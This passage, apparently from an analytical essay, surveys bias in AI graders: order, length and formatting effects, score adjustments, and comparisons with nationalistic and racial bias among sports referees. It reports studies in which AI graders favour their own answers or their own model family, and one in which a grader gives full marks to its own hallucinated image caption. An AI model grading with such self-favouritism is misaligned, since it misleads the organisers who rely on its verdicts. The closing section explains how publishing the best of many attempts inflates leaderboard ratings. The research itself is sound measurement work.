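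Reversal rates also vary by task. The median among 16 of these graders was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed themselves less often on JudgeBench. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models graded chatbot answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31% of verdicts on average and 24% for the most consistent grader, including changes to and from a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one collection of long texts.

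Much of this variation depends on how close the two answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized models on student essays that people had already rated and on school reading passages that teachers had rated for ease of understanding. The table shows how often three of the models reversed themselves on the quarter of pairs with the closest ratings and on the quarter with the widest gaps.

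| Grader | Material | Reversals, closest pairs | Reversals, furthest pairs | Reversals favouring the first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Passages | 34% | 4% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Essays | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Passages | 27% | 3% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Essays | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Passages | 91% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Essays | 81% | 47% | 100% |

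GPT-5.4-mini and Ministral favoured the first text on one task and the second on the other, so subtracting the bias measured on reading passages from the essay results would have made the essay results more biased.

Brocai and Becker argue that overall reversal rates make graders look less useful than they are. Gemma-3-4B reversed 78% of its verdicts on the passages and GPT-5.4-nano only 22%, but their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. When each pair is graded in both orders, most reversals become ties between similar texts, and the pairs that differ widely in quality determine the ranking. The argument is persuasive when contestants vary widely in ability. It is much less so for two leading models with nearly equal scores, because their answers mostly form close pairs, and Brocai and Becker accept that such pairs matter more in that case.

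The newest general-purpose models seem largely free of order bias when grading ordinary chatbot answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the order of the answers hardly affected their verdicts. But swapping did change the verdicts of all eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Typed decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much, so order bias may return as organisers adopt cheaper graders. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone also reduced a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

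### Changing the prompt

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask for a verdict in both orders and record a win only if the two agree. This discards little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders' verdicts matched the correct answer on 60 to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where they were consistent, but on only 47 to 51%, about chance, where they reversed. The paper also predicted reversals from the model's internal activity after a single reading, which might let an organiser run the second reading only when it is likely to matter.

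Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, and reported detailed results for four of the others: asking in both orders, using a rubric with five criteria, telling the grader to reason step by step before deciding, and combining all three. Testing these four against the plain prompt with five graders gives 20 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Soumik therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

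Three gains in agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench were statistically significant in a regression that allows for some questions being harder than others. The combined strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's to 65.2%. Under a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combined strategy were significant. No strategy significantly improved agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

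Asking in both orders instead lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama, and all three drops remained statistically significant after correction. Scoring partly explains the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so extra ties from the grader often matched theirs, whereas LLMBar has no ties, so every tie from the grader counts as an error. In a contest between two systems, a tie gives each side half a point, which loses some precision but favours neither side. Step-by-step reasoning, which produces a single verdict, raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

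The combined strategy agreed best with people on MT-Bench, but it left Gemini 2.5 Pro's style bias almost unchanged at 0.74 and raised Claude's from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning lowered these two scores to 0.60 and 0.49, respectively, but moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to 0.26. No strategy reduced length bias across all the graders. An organiser who chose a prompt for its accuracy could therefore get fewer errors overall, while the remaining errors still favoured the same contestants.

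Telling the grader to ignore irrelevant features is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues told every grader to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the systems, but all eight typed decision models were still biased on at least three of twelve tests. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate grader so that neat formatting cannot raise the score for accuracy. A grader that scores only accuracy could still mistake neatness for accuracy, so this approach would need testing too. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before grading, which addresses style bias more directly. The drawback is that a table or a block of code may be the clearest way to answer some questions.

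### Auditing a grader

These biases vary so much between models and tasks that an organiser has to test the particular grader, prompt and type of question in use. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND for this purpose. The software uses a language model to alter a sample of answers with known grades. Some alterations should leave the grade unchanged, such as adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrasing the answer, or changing its length but not its content. Others should change the grade, such as rewriting a good answer so that it breaks the rubric. The software also submits identical answers repeatedly to measure random variation in the grades, writes new answers to fit each level of a grading scale, and edits records of AI agents at work so that they violate or satisfy the rules. A person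 can review the altered material before it goes to the grader.

Dev and colleagues tested four graders on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested layout changes, the graders did worst when only the layout had changed, and better when the text was paraphrased. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 15 of 16 agent records that software had edited to follow the rules, but only 11 of 16 that it had edited to break them. A grader that misses such violations would favour a contestant that breaks rules subtly.

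The samples are too small to rank the graders. Most tests used ten answers, and a grader that gets nine out of ten right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The software is more useful as a template for larger audits than for its results so far. It tests each answer separately, so an organiser who compares answers in pairs also needs to test whether swapping their order changes the grade.

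Norman and colleagues propose a minimum audit for graders that compare pairs. The organiser should ask for verdicts in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, use at least two benchmarks of different kinds, and check any very repeatable grader for order bias. They also recommend reporting Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

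On MT-Bench, their graders' raw agreement with people was about 80 to 85%, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap apparently arises mostly because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties. The researchers attribute it to chance, but if chance agreement is a third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. Soumik, who counted ties, found agreement of 58 to 66% on MT-Bench with the plain prompt. An organiser who quotes a grader's agreement with people should say how ties were counted.

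### Whether longer and formatted answers deserve to win

A grader's preference for long or formatted answers is a bias only if length and formatting add nothing of value. Headings can make an explanation easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a step that a shorter one omits. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

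To test the objection, Soumik and one other person chose between the markdown and plain versions of 30 answers. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five graders chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so a larger group could give a noticeably different figure. The graders preferred markdown most strongly for mathematics and factual questions and least strongly for creative writing, as one would expect if they were partly responding to real usefulness. Their preference is probably reasonable but too strong.

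Larger samples confirm that people reward presentation too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher for each standard deviation of extra bold type and 8% higher for each standard deviation of extra length, after allowing for the model and other features of the writing. Such votes can't show whether the bold type and length misled people or helped them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) also had difficulty separating length from quality, because the longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of its original pairs. The study regenerated answers at chosen lengths, but this could also change their quality.

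Whether an answer deserves an advantage for using bold type depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The advantage is a bias in a test of which answer is correct, but it may be deserved in a ranking of how well chatbots serve users.

#### Adjusting the scores

An organiser can leave the grader alone and adjust the scores afterwards. The standard method adds a term for presentation to the formula that turns verdicts into ratings:

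P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·d).

Here β_A and β_B are the two systems' strengths, d is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on the verdict. A program estimates the strengths and γ from the verdicts, and the organiser then sets d to zero to predict which system would win if the answers were equally long. Extra terms can account for headings, lists and bold type. *DIAL* (2026) treats answer order the same way.

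AlpacaEval 2.0 uses this method to adjust for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, from 0.93 to 0.98. The human votes were not adjusted for length, so the improvement suggests that the automatic grader favored long answers more than people did.

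In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the method to the human votes themselves. They divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra words counted for much more between short answers than between long ones. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

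The adjustment overcorrects when longer answers tend to be better. If a system's longer answers win because they explain more, the program attributes those wins to length and lowers the rating of every system that writes at length. Given the effect that Zilinskas and colleagues found, a system whose answers were one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 14 rating points, whether the extra words were padding or explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

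The length-adjusted score is also a guess when a system always writes more than the baseline, because there are no answers of equal length from which to estimate how it would do. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for such cases. Contestants can still exploit length, too. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved one model's length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking it for shorter or longer answers.

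The choice of adjustment can change a ranking considerably. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The adjusted rankings did not match independent tests of ability any more convincingly than the raw ones, so there is no good reason to treat either as the true order. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) does so for four of its ten leaderboards. If a model ranks highly on both, its position is not due to the features in the adjustment. If it ranks highly on only one, an organiser could rewrite a random sample of its answers at a different length or in plain text, check that the content is unchanged, and collect new verdicts.

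## Favouritism toward one's own side, in human judges and AI graders

A referee who ignores order, length and style may still favour a contestant from the referee's own country, race or model family. The most convincing studies compare the same contestant's results under different referees, because one group of contestants may score higher than another simply by performing better. If a contestant gets better results when a referee from their own side is present, without performing any better, the difference is due to favouritism. Sport provides many such comparisons because leagues and federations rotate their referees.

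### Judges from the contestant's own country

A panel of judges marks each figure skating performance, and the countries on the panel change from event to event. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared the marks that different judges gave the same performance. Judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did, where the standard deviation is the usual spread of judges' opinions about one performance. If those opinions follow a normal distribution, a bias of this size would lead a judge who is otherwise in the middle of the panel to rank the skater higher than two thirds of the panel does.

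Zitzewitz also compared each skater's marks at events with and without a judge from the skater's country. When a compatriot was on the panel, the other judges gave higher marks too, each adding about a third as much as the compatriot did. He attributes this to vote trading. If the compatriot on a nine-judge panel adds three units and the other eight judges add one each, the skater gains 11 units. Someone who compared the judges' marks for that performance would see only a two-unit gap between the compatriot and the rest, and would miss more than four fifths of the advantage.

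In ski jumping, the same comparison overstates the advantage. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that judges also favour their compatriots, but the other four judges on the panel lower their marks slightly in response. If the compatriot judge adds four units and each of the others takes away one, the jumper gains nothing, even though the compatriot's mark is five units above the rest.

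Later research also finds that ski-jumping judges are biased, but it doesn't agree that the bias is harmless. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski's *Nationalistic bias among international experts* compared marks for the same jumps from the 2010/11 to the 2016/17 seasons and confirmed that judges favour compatriots. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) estimates that the bias is 0.3 style points or more and could change almost 20% of final rankings. The effect on rankings depends on whether the other judges still compensate for the bias, and comparing marks within one jump can't show whether they do.

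Ski jumping's international federation picks the judges for major events and tends to choose the least biased, whereas skating's national federations tended to send their most biased. Ski-jumping judges also showed less bias at minor competitions, presumably to protect their chance of judging the Olympics, while skating judges showed more. A sincere preference for their own country's style is therefore unlikely to explain the bias, since it would not vary with the importance of the event. It also can't explain why judges from other countries raise their marks.

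#### Measuring the whole advantage

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. This made it impossible to compare compatriots with other judges directly. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, instead estimated the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, using the formula

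score = b·j + a + n + e.

Here j is 1 if the panel includes a judge from the skater's country and 0 if not, a is the skater's usual quality, n is how generously the panel marked that round, and e is everything else about the performance. The advantage b includes any effect of vote trading. Across 15,159 performances at 107 events under a new scoring system, b was 0.61 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.1.

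The estimate would be wrong if skaters performed better when a compatriot was judging. Zitzewitz tested this with the parts of the score that judges do not control: the preset value of each jump or spin and the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. A compatriot judge made no difference to either. The advantage appeared only in the judges' own marks and was larger for the more subjective ones. Skaters also did slightly better when compatriots were judging other disciplines at the same event, which is consistent with judges trading votes across disciplines.

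The union hoped that secrecy would reduce bias by letting judges break their promises to trade votes. Instead, the compatriot advantage grew by about 20% under secrecy, though the increase could be due to chance.

The bias remained at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Lev Akabas of the sports business outlet Sportico found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes favoured their own country's skaters, by an average of 1.93 points, and that the average rose to 3.34 points in the longer programmes. Across all the skating events, 49 of 59 judges gave compatriots higher marks than the other judges did, according to BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*. If each judge had been equally likely to lean either way, a count this lopsided would occur less than once in a million times. Before this analysis appeared, the union had said that a range of scores is normal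 and that it had full confidence in the marks.

On a nine-judge panel, an extra 1.93 points from one judge raises a simple average by only about 0.2 points, and discarding the highest and lowest marks usually reduces the effect further. But the figures compare judges within each performance, so they don't measure the effect of vote trading, which used to provide most of the advantage.

### Race and fouls in basketball

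The National Basketball Association (NBA) assigns crews of three referees to games in a way that is essentially unrelated to the players' race. Price and Wolfers (2007), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, used this to test whether referees favour players of their own race. Over 13 seasons, they compared the fouls called against the same player under crews of different racial make-up. They adjusted for how often each player fouls and how strict each referee is overall, so the result would not be affected if black players fouled more often or white referees were stricter with all players.

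Price and Wolfers found that basketball players had up to 4% fewer fouls called against them, and scored up to 2.5% more points, when the refereeing crew's race matched their own. The effects are small for one player, but most of a team can benefit or suffer in the same game. Predominantly black teams won appreciably more or less often depending on the race of the crew.

The league rejected the finding. It said that its own records, which unlike the public statistics identified the referee who called each foul, showed no bias. The objection is reasonable, since a crew's membership only indirectly indicates who made a call. However, a crew's make-up could also affect how its other members referee or how the players behave, and the crew-level comparison includes these effects because it measures the overall effect on players, whichever referee caused it. Price and Wolfers (2010) say in the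 published version that their results also can't show whether the bias came from white referees, black referees or both.

Newspapers and television covered the study widely in May 2007, which created a second natural experiment. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2013) found that the bias continued after the original data ended but disappeared after the coverage. The bias did not return during the four years examined in an early version of the paper.

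Pope and colleagues at first thought the most likely explanation was that referees had become aware of their bias and changed how they made decisions. The published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and also considers pressure from the league and changes in how players behaved. The timing makes it plausible that publicity removed the bias, but there was no comparison league with the same bias and no publicity. If publicity did work, it may be because the league could identify and discipline its referees. Skating officials had known about national bias for years without eliminating it.

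### Crowd pressure in football

Referees can favour a side they do not belong to if the spectators favour it. At the end of a football match, the referee adds time to make up for stoppages and has some discretion over how much. Luis Garicano, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Canice Prendergast studied this decision in Spain's top division in a 2005 paper. Referees added about four minutes when the home team was losing by one goal, and about two when it was winning by one. They showed no such bias when the match was not close.

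The comparison can reveal favouritism because extra time helps the home team when it is behind and hurts it when it is ahead. A referee who was simply generous with added time would be generous in both cases. Some of the extra minutes might be justified, since visiting teams might waste more time when they are winning, but the bias also varied with the size and composition of the crowd, as expected if referees were responding to the spectators.

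Alex Bryson and colleagues tested crowd pressure more directly by comparing football matches with and without spectators in several countries during the 2019/20 season. They found that referees showed away teams fewer yellow cards when there was no crowd. This supports the idea that crowds bias referees' decisions, although the players may also have behaved differently without a crowd.

### Separating self-preference from quality in AI graders

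Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from others. It matters most when a company uses its own model to grade its own products, but it can affect any ranking that includes the grader or a closely related model.

A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. Suppose neutral judges choose a model's answers over a rival's 70% of the time, and the model chooses them 78% of the time. In the earlier formula, the model's lead in merit m is 0.85 in log-odds and its tilt b is 0.42, or about 73 rating points. Someone who used only the 78% figure and assumed the answers were equally good would estimate the tilt at 1.27, about three times the correct value.

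One way to separate favouritism from a justified preference is to use questions with checkable answers. A grader that prefers its own correct solution to a rival's wrong one has made no error, so the test for bias is whether it still prefers its own solution when that solution is wrong and the rival's is right. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2025. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found stronger models favoured themselves more, but largely because their answers were better.

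Even a grader's preference for its own wrong answer does not prove favouritism, because a grader that can't solve a problem may be fooled by any model's wrong answer. Dani Roytburg and colleagues, cited by Chae and colleagues, attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to graders' difficulty in judging hard questions. A fair test would therefore also measure how often the grader accepts similar wrong answers from other models.

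Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers must estimate quality another way. They can compare answers that other judges consider equally good, or give the same answer to different graders, as the sport studies compared the same players under different referees.

### Twenty models and equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used answers matched for quality to test 20 models. Each model answered the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to a question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

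Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from the others, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had it compare pairs of equally good answers by other models and counted how often it chose a designated answer in each pair both times. Their measure of self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

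| Grader | Chose its own answer both times | Chose the target both times | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell a good answer from a much worse one. Thirteen of the 20 chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The other seven included two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which did little better than chance. Their low scores may reflect trouble replying with a single letter, as the test required, rather than poor judgement.

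More capable graders were not reliably fairer. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 was strongly biased and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 was nearly neutral, although both chose the better answer 82% of the time. Among the 13 competent graders, the correlation between accuracy and self-preference was about 0.15. Capability could still matter, because the graders' accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and each score, based on 100 pairs, has a margin of error of about seven points.

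#### What the baseline leaves out

I don't think subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the grader chooses the longer answer in both orders, it chooses the target in only one of the two counts. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the grader is consistent, whatever its preferences, which explains why no baseline in the study exceeds 50%.

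A grader that favours headings and uses them in its own answers will appear to favour itself, even if it scores other answers with headings just as highly. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it favours a style it does not write in. A style preference would still bias a contest, but converting all the answers to one format might fix this. That would not work for a grader that favours its own answers regardless of style.

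The matching is also imperfect. The two models that judged quality gave scores with a correlation of only 0.66. When three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, they agreed with the automatic matching on about 80% of pairs. Yang and colleagues chose answers that were hard to separate, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher. Some of the measured self-preference could still be a real difference in quality that the two models missed.

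Yang and colleagues retested four models with new grading instructions, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The grader had to say which answer was better on each of the five criteria, rather than score each answer separately, and the answer that was better on most criteria won. Self-preference fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% for the other three models. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning before deciding sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

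### Telling the grader who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by giving the graders none of the contestants' prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same fixed list of 200, each a single sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. The models' tastes were distinct enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

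The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the others. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model rated its selections highly too. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each grader. With all ten graders, self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out two graders that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

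That result depends on leaving out two graders. But when Chae and colleagues kept all ten and let self-preference vary between them, the average was still not significantly different from zero. The graders differed widely, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point, so an average of zero does not mean that any particular grader is neutral. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern: the average self-preference of their 13 competent graders is only 0.03, but individual scores range from −0.23 to 0.31.

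In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a grader had rated almost equally, one its own and one by another model. They presented each selection to the grader both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
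|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the actual source made almost no difference. All ten graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six graders raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, by 0.28 and 0.44 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them, by 0.34.

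Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect with ordinary text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a similar style. Labelling a proposal as the grader's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The graders may treat a language model's ideas as original but hard to carry out, though it isn't clear why they would do this more for their own.

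Labelling a text with a model's real name can have a different effect from labelling it "your own". Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Muskan Saraf and colleagues in which labelling a text as Claude's raised its scores and labelling it as Gemini's lowered them. This made Claude look biased towards itself and Gemini biased against itself, but all the graders may have been responding to the two models' reputations. Anonymous labels avoid this problem but make the experiment less like a real contest, in which a grader would usually see either a name or nothing.

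Organisers can prevent label effects by hiding who wrote each answer. This is harder when a model reviews and revises its own work, because the instructions usually say whose work it is.

### Models from the same family

An AI grader can also favour answers from other models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of older open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 questions, a grader from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. No model graded its own answers. A family received one point for winning a comparison in both orders and half a point if the two verdicts conflicted.

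An obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare a grader's support for its own family with its support for the other three. But this mixes favouritism with quality. Awuni and colleagues write the support that grader j gives family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the family's general strength and γ_jc is any special treatment that this grader gives it. Both b and γ average zero across the four families, and γ also averages zero across the four graders. The obvious measure for family f then equals 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which is high for any strong family. If we instead compare family f's own grader with the other three graders of the same family's answers, b_f cancels and leaves 4/3 × γ_ff.

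| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other three | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi graders each gave its own family 7.6 points more support than the other graders did. But the obvious measure, how often a grader prefers its own family's answers, makes the Qwen grader look very biased and the Yi grader neutral. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, so its grader's favouritism only brought them up to about an even score (49.7%).

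The average bias was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Averaging over the four families cancels differences in quality, and on average a grader gave its own family 55.1% support, which is about the same as a tilt of 0.2 in the earlier formula. Awuni and colleagues point out that 6.7 points is larger than each of eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of one AlpacaEval ranking, where the typical gap was about one point. The two scales measure different things, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the bias could matter.

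The graders might have favoured their own family's answers for real qualities that the other graders did not credit. To test this, two people independently compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for their verdicts did not reduce the estimated favouritism, but the two people agreed on only 266 pairs, so small differences in quality could have gone undetected. Leaving out the Qwen grader reduced the average bias from 6.7 to 3.7 points, so the bias was not equally strong across the panel.

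Order bias probably hides some of the favouritism. The graders reversed 55% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counted as a tie. On the pairs they judged consistently, the favouritism was 21 points. That figure may be too high, because those pairs come disproportionately from certain graders and certain kinds of question.

### Graders of image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) tested twelve models that can process both images and text. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores.

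Koyama and colleagues rescaled the average scores from each of the twelve graders to the same mean and spread. A model's self-preference is the number of standard deviations by which its rescaled score for its own captions exceeds the graders' average for them. All twelve models had positive self-preference, with and without the human captions. If each model had been equally likely to score its own captions above or below the average, the chance of twelve positive results in either test alone would be about 1 in 4,000.

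With the human captions, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55. The highest possible score with twelve graders is about 3.3, so InternVL's rating of its own captions was far from the other graders' ratings. The scores don't measure the bias in marks, because a model can get a high score by overrating itself only slightly if the other graders nearly agree.

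In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most of the graders gave this caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks, probably because it misread the image in the same way when grading as when writing. A grader can therefore favour its own work without recognising it or liking its style, by repeating the mistake that produced it. This may be why all the caption graders favoured their own work but not all the text graders did, although the two studies also measured self-preference differently.

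Related models also sometimes favoured each other. Four models built on versions of Qwen gave one another 12 scores, 9 of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in its family, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other, so a list of model families would not have identified every pair with mutual favouritism.

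### Why graders favour their own side

A grader might recognise its own writing and then favour it. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Chae and colleagues found that telling a model it is looking at its own work is enough to change its verdict, but this does not show that models recognise their work without a label. In the unlabelled experiment, a simple program could often tell which model had made each selection, but the graders did not favour their own selections on average. Recognition also can't easily explain a preference for models from the same family, unless a grader mistakes their writing for its own.

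Familiar wording is another possible cause. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and Koki Wataoka and colleagues reported in 2024 that graders favour text to which they assign a higher probability. Awuni and colleagues measured these probabilities for every answer and found that graders gave each token in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. When they allowed for this difference, the estimated family preference fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

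The 61% does not measure how much of the bias familiarity causes. Another factor, such as similar training, could make a related model's answer both more predictable and more likely to be favoured, and predictable answers may also be clearer. To test the cause directly, a researcher would have to vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation because their graders showed no average preference for their own selections, which should have seemed the most familiar. I'm not convinced this counts against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, which concerns wording. All the selections used sentences from the same list, so no grader had written any of the words it was judging. But familiarity can't be the only cause, because the labels changed the scores of identical selections.

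Shared training data could explain why favouritism extends to related models. The later LLaVA models reused parts of LLaVA-1.5 or material from its training, and Koyama and colleagues think this is why LLaVA-1.5 favours them. They suggest that shared data or training standards may also link GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, but the companies have not published enough about their data for anyone to check. Shared training is compatible with the other explanations, because it could give two models similar wording, preferences and errors.

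These causes need different remedies. Hiding the author's name removes the effect of a label, and rewriting every answer in the same style might reduce the effect of familiar wording. Neither would have stopped Gemini from accepting the beekeeper it had imagined in the image. Only a grader that read the image differently, or a person who looked at it, could have caught that error.

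## Organisers with a stake in the result

Even a fair grader can produce a biased ranking if the organiser has favoured one side. The organiser decides who may enter, how many attempts each entrant gets, how often each one competes and who sees the questions in advance. Organisers of AI evaluations often have a stake in the result because the companies they rank are also their customers. In some cases the organiser is one of those companies.

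### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose one company enters a single version of its model on a leaderboard and publishes whatever rating it gets. Another privately enters ten versions, each as good as the first company's, and publishes only the highest rating. Every rating contains some noise, so all eleven versions are equally likely to rate highest. Ten of them belong to the second company, so it ranks above the first about 91% of the time. With n versions the chance is n / (n + 1), however small the noise is.

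The size of the lead depends on the noise in the ratings. For well-matched models, a rating based on v votes has a standard error of about 347/√v points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The highest of ten normally distributed ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, and the highest of 27 is 2.00 too high.

| Versions tested | Chance of beating an equal rival | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
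|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 67% | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 91% | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 96% | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 98% | 25 points | 14 points |

Every vote here is honest, so auditing the voters would find nothing wrong. If the best of 27 versions collects 2,000 more votes after its release and the organiser pools them with the first 1,000, the inflation falls from 22 points to about 7. Discarding the first 1,000 votes removes it entirely.

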